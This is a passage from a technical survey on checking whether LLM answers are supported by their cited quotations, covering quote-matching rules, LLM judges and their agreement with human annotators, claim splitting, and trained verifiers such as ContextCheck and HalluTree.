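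Other projects allow for small copying errors by scoring how similar two strings are. *EviGen* (2026), which deals with quotations from clinical notes, slides the quotation along the source and accepts it if the best match scores at least 90 out of 100. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, each piece must reach that score. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether a paper's ideas are new, uses a much lower threshold, a confidence score above 0.6. An earlier paper can count against a new one's originality only if at least one quotation passes.

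Looser rules reduce false alarms but let through more altered quotations, and a small alteration can reverse the meaning. Guideline Central reprints a recommendation that people with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy "should not be treated with atenolol", to avoid harm to the fetus. If someone quoted that recommendation from its start to the word "atenolol" but left out "not", the quotation would still score about 96 under the *EviGen* rule.

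The elided rule used by Zhang and colleagues has a similar gap. Suppose a model quoted the recommendation as "who become pregnant should … be treated with atenolol". This invented quotation would pass, because both pieces are longer than ten characters and occur in the right order. The judge isn't given the section that the quotation came from, so it would probably rate a claim that pregnant patients should take atenolol as fully supported.

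Elided quotations were rare in the study, making up no more than 0.3% of citations for eleven of the fourteen models, though they made up 7.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's. Banning ellipses would not solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that accepts a quotation only if it is one unbroken stretch of text with at least two words and eight characters. "Treated with atenolol" would meet that standard. The system therefore also requires a model to confirm that it has checked the context of each quotation. For a study like this one, a simple safeguard would be to show the judge a few sentences on either side of the quotation, provided the judge still had to base its verdict on the quotation.

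Code can help a little with checking meaning, especially with numbers. In the same fact-checking system, a numerical comparison must list each value with its quotation and time period, and the periods must match. A simpler rule that flags any number in the claim that is missing from the quotation would have caught the 12 in the aspirin claim without a judge. It would also raise false alarms, for example when the source has "half" and the answer has "50%".

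Another option is "deterministic quoting", a technique introduced by Matt Yeung in which the model only chooses a passage and ordinary code fetches the words from a database. As the programmer Simon Willison (2024) points out, this prevents altered quotations, but the model may still choose misleading ones. The technique would not have changed Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate, because all of that model's quotations were already genuine.

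### Genuine quotations, incomplete support

The table follows the claims of seven models through the checks. Each percentage is a share of all the model's claims.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | At least partially supported | Fully supported (certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
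| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini lost many claims before the judge saw them, because they left out citations or altered the quotations. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost almost none until the last stage. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the quote check, and both scored about 98% when partial support counted as enough. When full support was required, Claude Opus 5 scored half as high as GPT-5.4.

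Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, found a similar gap in a different medical task. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both. The models also had to quote supporting text. Depending on the model, 83.3% to 91.2% of runs produced a genuine quotation, but a judge found that the quotation supported the answer in 48.0% to 78.8% of cases. When the researchers kept only the supported answers, accuracy rose, but fewer trials had an answer. Support was a useful sign of correctness here, probably because the answer had to come from the same short abstract as the quotation.

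Zhang and colleagues sorted the claims that fell short into four types. The table adds up their counts for all fourteen models.

| Type of shortfall | What is wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | It includes a point that the quotation does not mention | 2,725 | 87% |
| Strength inflation | It makes a point more certain or forceful, such as turning "may consider" into "should" | 293 | 9% |
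| Scope inflation | It extends a point to a wider group, such as from people with diabetes to all patients | 115 | 4% |
| Causal upgrade | It turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

The rubric probably undercounts additions, because when a claim both exaggerates one point and adds another, the judge has to record it as an exaggeration.

Some additions would seem obvious to a specialist. In one answer, the model GLM-5.2 wrote that two statins could lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, and gave doses for both. The quotation mentioned "high-intensity" reductions but no percentages or doses. A cardiologist would probably read "high-intensity" as at least 50%, but the judge could not use that knowledge. This restriction is reasonable if the quotation has to convince any reader on its own. For a tool that only cardiologists use, the rubric could include a list of standard definitions.

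When the judge searched the sections that the models had read, it found the missing evidence for the great majority of the additions. There were only two contradictions among 7,049 claims.

The pattern can be quite different when a model writes from memory. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European guidelines without showing it the text, then checked its claims against the guidelines. They confirmed that 59 distinct claims contradicted the source. Of these, 25 contained a wrong number and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. A rubric designed for answers written with the source at hand may need finer categories for errors like these.

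### Long sentences and short quotations

A long sentence gives the judge more points to find unsupported. More than half of Claude Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation ran to 35 words or more, against 29% of GPT-5.4's. Zhang and colleagues compared the models within bands of similar length:

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5, fully supported | GPT-5.4, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
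| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

GPT-5.4 did better in every length band. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate in each band, its strict support rate would have risen from 37.8% to about 44%. GPT-5.4's rate was 76.9%, so claim length accounts for less than a fifth of the gap.

The amount of quoted text does not explain the rest. Relative to claim length, Claude Opus 5 quoted about as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose strict support rate was 73.5%. Which passage a model quotes must also matter.

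The original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which may have encouraged the models to quote too little. Zhang and colleagues reran the test, asking for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes". Quotations became 27% longer on average, and the strict support rate rose for all fourteen models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%.

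The certified claim rate rose by about 9 points on average, less than the strict support rate did. For GPT-4.1 mini it fell from 13.2% to 8.3%, because the model cited sources for fewer of its claims. Some of the average gain may be chance, because the researchers ran the original prompt three times but compared the new one with only the first run, which was low for most models. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% on the three runs. Compared with the average of all three runs, the average gain in the certified claim rate is a little over 7 points. That is still a large improvement for a change to one instruction, and it suggests that the original scores partly measured how the models interpreted "short".

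### Checking the judge

Two people labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had rated 30 of the sampled claims as fully supported, 30 as partially supported, and 10 as neither.

| Judge's verdict | Pairs | Annotator 1 agreed | Annotator 2 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Partially supported | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Not supported or contradicted | 10 | 8 | 7 |

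Cohen's kappa was 0.858 between the judge and one annotator, 0.810 between the judge and the other, and 0.853 between the two annotators. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other.

In all six disagreements with the first annotator and all eight with the second, the judge gave the claim less credit than the annotator did. This makes it slightly strict, whereas GPT-4o at TREC was lenient. One possible reason is that the prompt tells the judge to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit when it cannot decide between two. The prompt limits this rule to "a true toss-up", but a model may apply it more widely. The researchers would have had to run the judge without the rule to find out whether it caused the strictness.

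For clinical answers, a strict judge is usually safer, because wrongly rejecting a claim means someone has to look up a passage that was fine, while wrongly accepting one may lead a clinician to rely on advice that the guideline does not contain. The annotators found no wrong acceptances, but 30 pairs are too few to rule them out. Even if one in ten of the judge's acceptances were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time.

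The judge's strictness also cannot explain Claude Opus 5's low score. The annotators raised four or five of the 30 partial verdicts to full support. If the same proportion applied to all of Claude Opus 5's partial verdicts, its strict support rate would rise from 37.8% to between 46% and 48%, still far below GPT-5.4's.

Both annotators were study authors. They did not know the judge's verdicts, but they probably knew clearly what the rubric meant by a "point" and by "explicit" support. Their agreement with the judge is good evidence that it applied the rubric as the research team intended. Clinicians who had only the written definitions might agree less with the judge and with each other.

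Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3 judge the full set of claims, and these judges applied the same rubric differently. Each column below gives the strict support rate according to one judge.

| Model that wrote the answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 77.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
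| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5% | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8% | 31.1% | 24.0% |

GPT-5 mini's verdicts were close to those of the original judge (kappa 0.788). Grok 4.3 agreed with it less (kappa 0.647) and was stricter towards every model, which lowered strict support rates by an average of 11.6 points. The rates had risen by about as much when the researchers improved the prompt for writing answers, so a developer who changed the prompt and the judge at the same time might see no progress.

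The scores also fell by different amounts, from 5.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 19.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so subtracting a fixed amount would not make them comparable. The ranking changed much less, and 86 of the 91 possible pairs of models were in the same order under Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Nobody compared Grok 4.3's verdicts with human labels, but since DeepSeek V4 Flash was stricter than the annotators, Grok 4.3's verdicts were probably further from theirs.

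DeepSeek V4 Flash judged its own answers as well as the other models', and a judge may favour its own writing. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this. DeepSeek's answers lost slightly more than the average under both of the other judges, but the Gemini models' answers lost more. The researchers could not rule out that DeepSeek gained some advantage from also being the claim filter.

Judges can do much worse on clinical guidelines when the task is harder. In the study by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini compared each claim with five passages found by a search and decided whether they supported it, refuted it or did neither. The researchers reviewed by hand all 606 contradictions it reported, and a practising physician confirmed the errors they found in the answers. Of the 606 claims, 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, so the judge was wrong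 about them. The other 87 matched an outside source or a different version of the guidelines.

These counts include repeats because the researchers ran each question twelve times under different search settings. Many of the 37 claims that followed another version of the guidelines may also have conflicted with the text the judge was given. Even if all 37 judgments are counted as correct, the judge was right in only 53% of cases.

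A weaker model may explain part of the difference from the Johns Hopkins results, but the tasks also differed. DeepSeek V4 Flash read a sentence beside a short quotation that the answering model had picked out. GPT-4.1 mini first had to find the relevant line in five passages, then check that it applied to the same patients and used the same units.

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 check 906 of the verdicts. The two models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505. The physician reviewed 100 of the claims that GPT-4.1 mini had accepted, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, as were two of the other 89. With so few errors the exact ratio is uncertain, but it is sensible for a human reviewer to start with claims on which two judges disagree.

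## Making the judge quote the passage behind its verdict

A verdict with no quotation, like those GPT-4o gave at TREC, is hard to dispute. If the judge also copies out the words it relied on, code can confirm that the passage contains them, and a person can quickly decide whether they justify the verdict. The answering models in the clinical study supplied quotations for their claims, and a judge can do the same for its verdicts.

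### What the judge writes down

A usable record has four fields: the claim, a span copied from the passage, what that span leaves out, and the verdict. The source for the bridge answer was "The bridge opened in 1932 and was closed to lorries in 1998 after cracks were found." A good judge would fill in the record like this:

| Claim | Copied span | What the span leaves out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
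| The bridge opened in 1932 | "The bridge opened in 1932" | Nothing | Fully supported |
| The bridge was closed in 1998 because of cracks | "closed to lorries in 1998 after cracks were found" | Closure to other traffic; cracks as the cause | Partially supported |
| The bridge reopened in 2003 | None found | The whole claim | Not supported |

The verdict comes last because a language model writes its output in order. A span written before the verdict can influence it, but a span written afterwards can only defend it. (A model that reasons before answering may already have settled on a verdict.)

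Zhang and colleagues used a similar record for their support judge. The judge wrote brief reasoning, copied the words that supported the claim or put "NOTHING_FOUND", and then gave the verdict and the type of shortfall. Naming the missing detail is more useful than naming a type, because whoever repairs the answer then knows what to look for.

Code can then check the judge's record. The span must pass the quote check, every verdict except "not supported" must have a span, and "fully supported" is allowed only if the judge has listed nothing in the claim that the span leaves out. The last rule catches cases where the judge records that the span omits a cause stated in the claim but still marks the claim "fully supported".

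If the judge's quote doesn't appear in the passage, its verdict is void and shouldn't be counted as "not supported". For example, the judge might quote "the bridge was opened in 1932" from a passage that supports the claim but doesn't contain those exact words. Marking the claim "not supported" would count the judge's mistake against the answer. It is better to run the judge again, and to have a person check the claim if the second quote fails too. The number of void verdicts should appear beside the score, since difficult claims may be more likely to be excluded.

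*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a system in which models propose findings with quoted source text, and code derives the verdict from the accepted findings by a fixed rule. If the findings don't permit a verdict, the system abstains, and one version then uses the verdict of a separate single judge. The paper cautions that the record of findings and quotes explains why the procedure permits a verdict but doesn't prove that the verdict is true. For example, a judge could quote only "The bridge" as evidence for the reopening claim and still pass the quote check.

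### Silence has no quotation

A judge can quote words that support or contradict a claim. If an answer said that the bridge opened in 1942, the words "opened in 1932" would show the conflict. But no quote can show that the passage doesn't mention 2003. "None found" is only the judge's report that it looked, and a careless judge could write it for every claim without ever failing a quote check.

A "not supported" verdict therefore needs a different audit. A person can check a "supported" verdict by reading the quoted passage and a sentence or two around it, but to confirm that no passage supports a claim, they have to read everything the judge was supposed to search, which may be a whole guideline chapter.

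Two tests take less work and catch some of the errors. A second model can repeat the search, and a person can quickly check anything it finds. An auditor can also insert supporting sentences at random places in the passages and count how many the judge finds. But inserted sentences may be easier to find than real evidence, which often uses different words from the claim.

The other verdicts also depend partly on what is absent from the passage. For a verdict of partial support, the quoted span proves one part of the claim, but the judge must search the rest of the passage to know that the other part is missing. Even a span that fully supports a claim can't rule out an exception elsewhere in the source.

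*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was an option. On 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labelled as conflicting, four other judges chose one side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases. Nobody has independently confirmed those labels, so some of these choices may have been defensible. If the record had separate fields for supporting and opposing spans, a reader could at least see which evidence the judge had set aside.

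### Searching the guidelines a second time

Many claims in the clinical study lacked full support because the answer's quotation left out a detail. To find out whether the guidelines contained that detail, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the question, the claim and every section the answering model had read, and asked it to copy supporting passages word for word. They counted only passages that passed the quote check.

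For Claude Opus 5, this search covered 345 partially supported claims and recovered 316 of them. Counting these with the 244 claims that already had full support raises the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% (560 of 658). Across all fourteen models, the search recovered 94% of the 2,607 claims it covered.

The quote check proves that the recovered words are in the guidelines. Only the searching model judged whether those words support the claim, because the researchers didn't send the passages back to the support judge. The two human annotators had tested the support judge but not this search.

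The search may have applied a looser standard than the support judge. Its prompt required the passages to support the whole claim, but it lacked the support judge's detailed definitions and the instruction to give less credit when undecided between two verdicts. The paper's description of the step is less strict than the prompt, requiring only a span that states the missing part. Under that description, a passage mentioning 12 weeks of pregnancy might complete the aspirin claim even if it concerned a different treatment.

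Every model had a high recovery rate, from 87.0% to 97.8%. Either the models nearly always wrote from the text they had read, or the search accepted too much. The researchers could have tested whether the search was too lenient by giving some claims details that aren't in the guidelines and counting how many of those claims it still "recovered".

However, the main finding would hold even with a good deal of error. If half the passages recovered for Claude Opus 5 were inadequate, its share of supported claims would still be 61%. This is good evidence that much of what its quotations left out was in the guidelines. But a clinician reading the original answer would not see the missing evidence, so the 85.1% is a poor measure of how easy the answer is to verify.

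The recovered figure is harder to interpret for models that quoted badly. Claude Haiku 4.5's figure rose only from 24.9% to 38.6%, but the search didn't cover the 150 of its 345 claims that had no genuine quotation, and the guidelines may support many of those.

### Contradicted or merely not mentioned

Treating claims that the sources don't mention as claims they contradict can make a model look far less accurate than it is. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. Articles written this way contain many details that the sources don't cover.

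The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, chose between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". Its prompt allowed "refuted" only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with the claim, and gave three worked examples. For a claim that dates a school to 1920, the verdict is "refuted" if the evidence dates it to 1850, and "insufficient" if the evidence contains only the facts that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes. The verdict is also "insufficient" if the claim mentions a Bauhaus influence and the evidence does not.

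In articles by GPT-5 mini on 567 subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If it had labelled one in ten of the insufficient claims as refuted, the refuted share would have more than tripled, to about 4%. The rubric's insufficient category includes partly supported claims as well as claims the passages don't address.

The judge had to give its verdict before its explanation, and the prompt didn't ask for a quotation. As a safeguard, code searched the explanation for each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed the verdict to "insufficient" if it found one. This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

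That figure doesn't measure how often the judge marked a claim as contradicted when the evidence didn't address it. The code would miss explanations that used other words, and it could overturn a correct verdict, such as one explained by "The evidence does not mention 1920 and dates the school to 1850", which describes a real contradiction. Requiring the judge to copy the conflicting statement would be a better safeguard, because if the evidence didn't address the claim, the judge would have nothing suitable to copy. It could still copy an irrelevant sentence, so someone would have to check that the statement and the claim were incompatible.

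Saeed and Razniewski also had a person review 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other websites, with equal numbers of each verdict. The reviewer saw the claim, the evidence and the judge's verdict, and either agreed or chose another label. They report these rates of agreement:

| Source of the evidence | "Supported" verdicts | "Refuted" verdicts | "Insufficient" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
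| Wikipedia (33 of each) | 87.9% | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Other websites (10 of each) | 93.3% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Some of these figures can't be right. Agreement on ten cases cannot be 93.3%, and the reviewer's totals fit either nine or ten agreements. In the Wikipedia sample, 81.8% agreement on the 33 "refuted" verdicts would mean that the reviewer accepted 27 of them, but according to the reported totals, the reviewer labelled only 24 claims as refuted. If that total is correct, agreement on "refuted" was at most 73%.

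Agreement may also be higher than it would have been in a blind audit, because assessors who see a judge's label tend to keep it, as TREC's organisers found. "Refuted" still had the lowest agreement in both samples, which suggests that the rule and its examples did not fully solve the problem.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, since the reviewer labelled 37 of the 99 claims as supported and the judge 33. But the sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, while "supported" is far more common than "refuted" in the full results. If the reported agreement rates hold there, about 8 of the 68.4 percentage points would move out of "supported" and at most about 2 would move in. The true share of supported claims would then be closer to 62%, though this estimate is rough because it rests on so few disagreements.

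### Reasons that don't determine the verdict

A judge can quote a genuine and relevant span without basing its verdict on it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests for this by removing the supporting evidence and asking again. Current models often kept their original verdict, which suggests they were relying partly on knowledge from training. The paper proposes training verifiers on examples with the evidence removed, so they learn when to withdraw a verdict.

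An auditor can run the same test on a judge's quotations. If the auditor deletes "opened in 1932 and" from the bridge passage, the judge should no longer find the claim about the opening supported. If the judge still accepts the claim, it must be relying on something else. In a longer passage, the auditor would first have to check that no other sentence gives the date.

A judge can sometimes recognise the relevant evidence without using it in its verdict. Xu asked judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence supported both sides. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side. Having judges list the evidence on each side before deciding reduced these errors, but many remained. Part of the reduction came from judges labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

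Zhang and Yang (2026) report a more extreme example in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote a specific justification for each research proposal it reviewed, yet gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Someone reading only the justifications could have thought the judge was working well. The task was scoring quality rather than checking support, but a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee a sound verdict in a support check either.

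Code can find some of these mismatches. *VERDI* (2026) describes two measures calculated from a judge's written analysis. The first is how much of the analysis is based on quoted source text, and the second is the share of its intermediate conclusions that agree with the final verdict. Neither needs another model call, so a developer could use both to choose verdicts for human review.

### Whether quoting first makes judges more accurate

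Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges are harder to sway when they quote evidence before giving a verdict. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, each labelled with the kind of system that had supposedly written it. In one version, the judge gave its verdict and then a short explanation. In another, it first wrote notes with quoted evidence, then scored and ranked the summaries from those notes, which it could not change.

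The researchers showed the judges false labels, then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave their verdict first changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that quoted first. Judges that worked through a list of criteria without fixed quotations changed their verdict in 76% to 82% of cases, hardly better than those that gave it first. Fixing the quotations before the verdict seems to have helped more than structured reasoning alone.

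Quoting first produced many more ties, but this experiment doesn't show that it made the judges more accurate. Most tests compared two paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was the right result, and a judge that always called a tie would have scored perfectly on those tests. A judge checking whether a passage supports a claim might reject supported claims if it became similarly cautious.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports the closest test on answers with sources. A judge looked for errors in 166 answers written from retrieved passages, in which people had already marked the errors. When the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, a drop of 14%. The share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point. That small loss is encouraging, because an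 invented detail may have no source sentence to cite against it, and the rule could have made the judge overlook such details.

However, the judge cited sentence numbers instead of copying text. The researchers also introduced the numbering and the citation rule together, so either could have produced the gain. The numbers may simply have made the source easier to navigate.

Other ways of working through the source first can make verdicts worse. In a separate test on summaries, Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the source before deciding, and accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. *DeepSciVerify* (2026), which checks whether scientific papers support the claims that cite them, reports that having a language model pick out passages for a verifier to read led to more correct matches but also more false ones. The paper's likely explanation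 is that the model chose passages that were on topic but did not strongly support the claim. A judge that quotes such a passage before its verdict could make the same mistake.

No published experiment seems to test the four-field record directly on support judging. Such a test would give one model the same claims and passages three times, asking for a verdict alone, a verdict then a quotation, and a quotation then a verdict. People who had not seen the model's output would label the claims for comparison. The results would need to include void verdicts and separate error rates for supported and unsupported claims, since quoting might improve one rate and worsen the other. The researchers would also need to repeat each version with the evidence in a different order, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* does for its single judge, to see how much the order alone changes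 the verdicts.

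## Splitting answers into claims, and trained models as verifiers

A judge's verdict, with or without a quotation, depends on the text the judge is given as the claim. In an invented answer about a town with two bridges, one sentence introduces the Mill Bridge and the next is "In winter, it closes to lorries and buses." The entire cited passage is "The Mill Bridge closes to lorries in winter."

| What the checker judges | Result |
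|---|---|
| "In winter, it closes to lorries and buses" | Partially supported, with no sign that buses are the problem |
| "It closes to lorries" | Uncertain, because the claim has lost the bridge's name and the condition "in winter" |
| "It closes in winter" | Not supported if it means all traffic, which the answer never claimed |
| "The Mill Bridge closes to lorries in winter" | Fully supported |
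| "The Mill Bridge closes to buses in winter" | Not supported |

As with the 1932 bridge, one verdict for the whole sentence is too coarse, but splitting too finely produces claims that are vague or that aren't in the answer. A good split repeats the name and the condition in each claim. Dropping a qualifier can also hide an error. If the answer contained "only in winter", a split that left out "only" would turn an unsupported claim into a supported one.

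Such faults can be common. In *FASTFACT*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined how SAFE, a system that checks long answers against web searches, split one 19-sentence answer into 57 claims. They considered 39 of the claims faulty. Some were ambiguous out of context, some repeated each other, and others were opinions or empty restatements. SAFE also missed statements that spanned more than one sentence. One answer can't establish a typical error rate, but such faults distort a score because repeated claims are counted twice and missing ones are left out.

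FASTFACT extracts claims from several sentences at a time, which gives the model more context. Missing claims were still the most common fault. People who corrected its lists of claims added an average of 2.2 per answer, removed 1.2, reworded 0.9 and left 14.8 unchanged.

### Reading each sentence in context

When a claim contains a pronoun that is unclear out of context, the usual remedy is to rewrite the claim so that it stands alone, but this takes extra computation and can introduce errors. ContextCheck, a trained verifier (Yin, Li and colleagues, *ContextCheck*, 2026), leaves the sentence as it is and reads it with the source document and every earlier sentence in the answer.

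In one example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and recommends "the former" for photography. The next sentence is "Its body is made of titanium." ContextCheck uses the earlier sentences only to work out that "its" refers to the Stellar Pro. It then looks for titanium in the product specifications, because the evidence has to come from the source.

Yin and colleagues trained ContextCheck, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on 96,000 examples. Most were single sentences. The others came from summaries of interviews and council meetings, and from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people had marked the unsupported parts. One version of ContextCheck gives only a verdict, and another writes out its reasoning first.

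The researchers built three test sets of sentences that depend on earlier ones. For the interview and meeting summaries, four language models labelled the sentences, and the researchers kept only those that all four labelled the same way. Three people then checked 120 of these, and their majority verdict matched the models' label on 118. The third set used RAGTruth's human labels. The researchers also used 14 existing test sets of single sentences.

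The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for supported and unsupported claims. In the three context-dependent sets, a verdict counted as correct only if the verifier also judged a rewritten, self-contained version of the sentence correctly.

| Test set | ContextCheck, verdict only | Best other trained verifier | GPT-4.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
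| Interview summaries (623 sentences) | 91.4 | 80.1 (HallOumi) | 91.7 |
| Meeting summaries (233) | 92.2 | 79.7 (HallOumi) | 89.9 |
| RAGTruth (654) | 83.6 | 79.5 (LettuceDetect) | 85.1 |
| Average of 14 single-sentence sets | 73.2 | 72.8 (ClearCheck) | 75.7 |

Reading the earlier sentences accounts for only part of the gain. Yin and colleagues trained another version of ContextCheck without them, and it scored 88.6 on the meeting summaries. That is 3.6 points below the full version but about 9 points above HallOumi, which reads the whole answer at once. ContextCheck also scored higher than MiniCheck, a verifier that reads each sentence alone, when the interview sentences were rewritten to be self-contained (93.4 versus 82.2).

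Much of the remaining advantage probably comes from training on the same kinds of summaries as those in the test set, with labels from three of the four models that labelled the test. GPT-4.1 was one of those models, so its high scores on the interview and meeting sets are also hard to interpret.

ContextCheck runs quickly. It took 317 seconds on the interview set, compared with 340 for a system that first resolved pronouns with a small separate model. The reasoning version took 480 seconds and scored lower on all three context-dependent sets, although it scored slightly higher on single sentences (73.5).

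### Claims that need inference

Some claims follow from a source that never states them. If a source dates the first synthesis of aspirin to 1897, the claim that this happened over a century ago is correct, but checking it requires the current year and a subtraction. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that treats such claims separately.

GPT-4o first splits a summary into claims, keeping each close to a whole sentence or clause and replacing pronouns with names. It then sorts them into opinions, general background facts, and claims that the source directly states or refutes. Two small trained verifiers, LettuceDetect and MiniCheck-FT5, check only the last group, and a claim fails only if both reject it.

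For claims that need inference, GPT-4o lists relevant facts from the source, adding common knowledge or arithmetic where necessary, and gives an initial verdict. It then writes a numbered argument in which each step names the facts it relies on, so a reader who disagrees can see which step to challenge. Finally, it checks the steps one by one and corrects the verdict if it finds a mistake. One claim was that SriLankan Airlines flew only Airbus aircraft apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. GPT-4o found evidence that the service had ended but none about the rest of the fleet, so the claim failed.

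Oomen and colleagues tested HalluTree on five parts of LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for judging whether a source supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this support "grounded factuality". The current benchmark combines 11 datasets with human labels. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a verifier that accepts every claim scores 50%. Each dataset counts equally in the overall average, whatever its size.

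| System | Average | Wikipedia | CNN news | BBC news | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluTree | 74.6 | 83.7 | 68.5 | 74.5 | 66.4 | 79.8 |
| HalluTree, all claims treated as stated | 67.2 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| HalluTree, all claims treated as inferred | 72.6 | 83.0 | 63.0 | 71.9 | 65.8 | 79.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 76.1 | 83.0 | 65.5 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
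| MiniCheck-FT5 alone | 73.5 | 72.4 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.6 | 74.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 81.1 |

Sorting the claims helped, since HalluTree did better with both routes than with either alone. It had the highest score on the Wikipedia set, where 58% of claims needed inference, but its lead of 0.7 points on 358 claims could easily be due to chance. On the interview summaries it did much worse than MiniCheck-FT5, one of its own components, so the extra steps must have introduced errors there.

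Splitting also makes it harder for a summary to pass, because every claim in it has to pass. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent. It would accept only 81% of fully supported summaries with four claims (0.95⁴). HalluTree partly offsets this by rejecting a claim only when both small verifiers reject it.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a similar trade-off in a checker that their company sells. It breaks each claim into parts and gives them to two or three models. On CNN news summaries, it caught 58% of unsupported claims, while one of its models reading each summary whole caught 37%. But it accepted only 71% of supported Wikipedia claims, while the same model accepted 88%. The checker also combines results from more than one model, so splitting may not explain all of the difference.

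### One model call or sixty

VeriScore makes about 60 calls and searches per answer. To speed it up, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to split an answer into claims and judge them in one pass. Their method, VeriFastScore, searches the web once per sentence instead of once per claim and puts all the results into one prompt. The model then writes a list of claims with verdicts.

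The average time spent splitting and judging fell from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds per answer, and average search time fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the whole process is 6.6 times as fast, although the totals of these averages differ by a factor of about 4.5.

The two methods agree more closely on overall scores than on individual claims. Of VeriScore's claims, VeriFastScore found 66% and gave the same verdict, found 17.6% but gave a different verdict, and missed 15%. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. Many errors cancel out in an average, as they did at TREC. Both methods also give credit for the number of checkable claims in an answer, so part of the correlation may come from counting claims rather than judging them.

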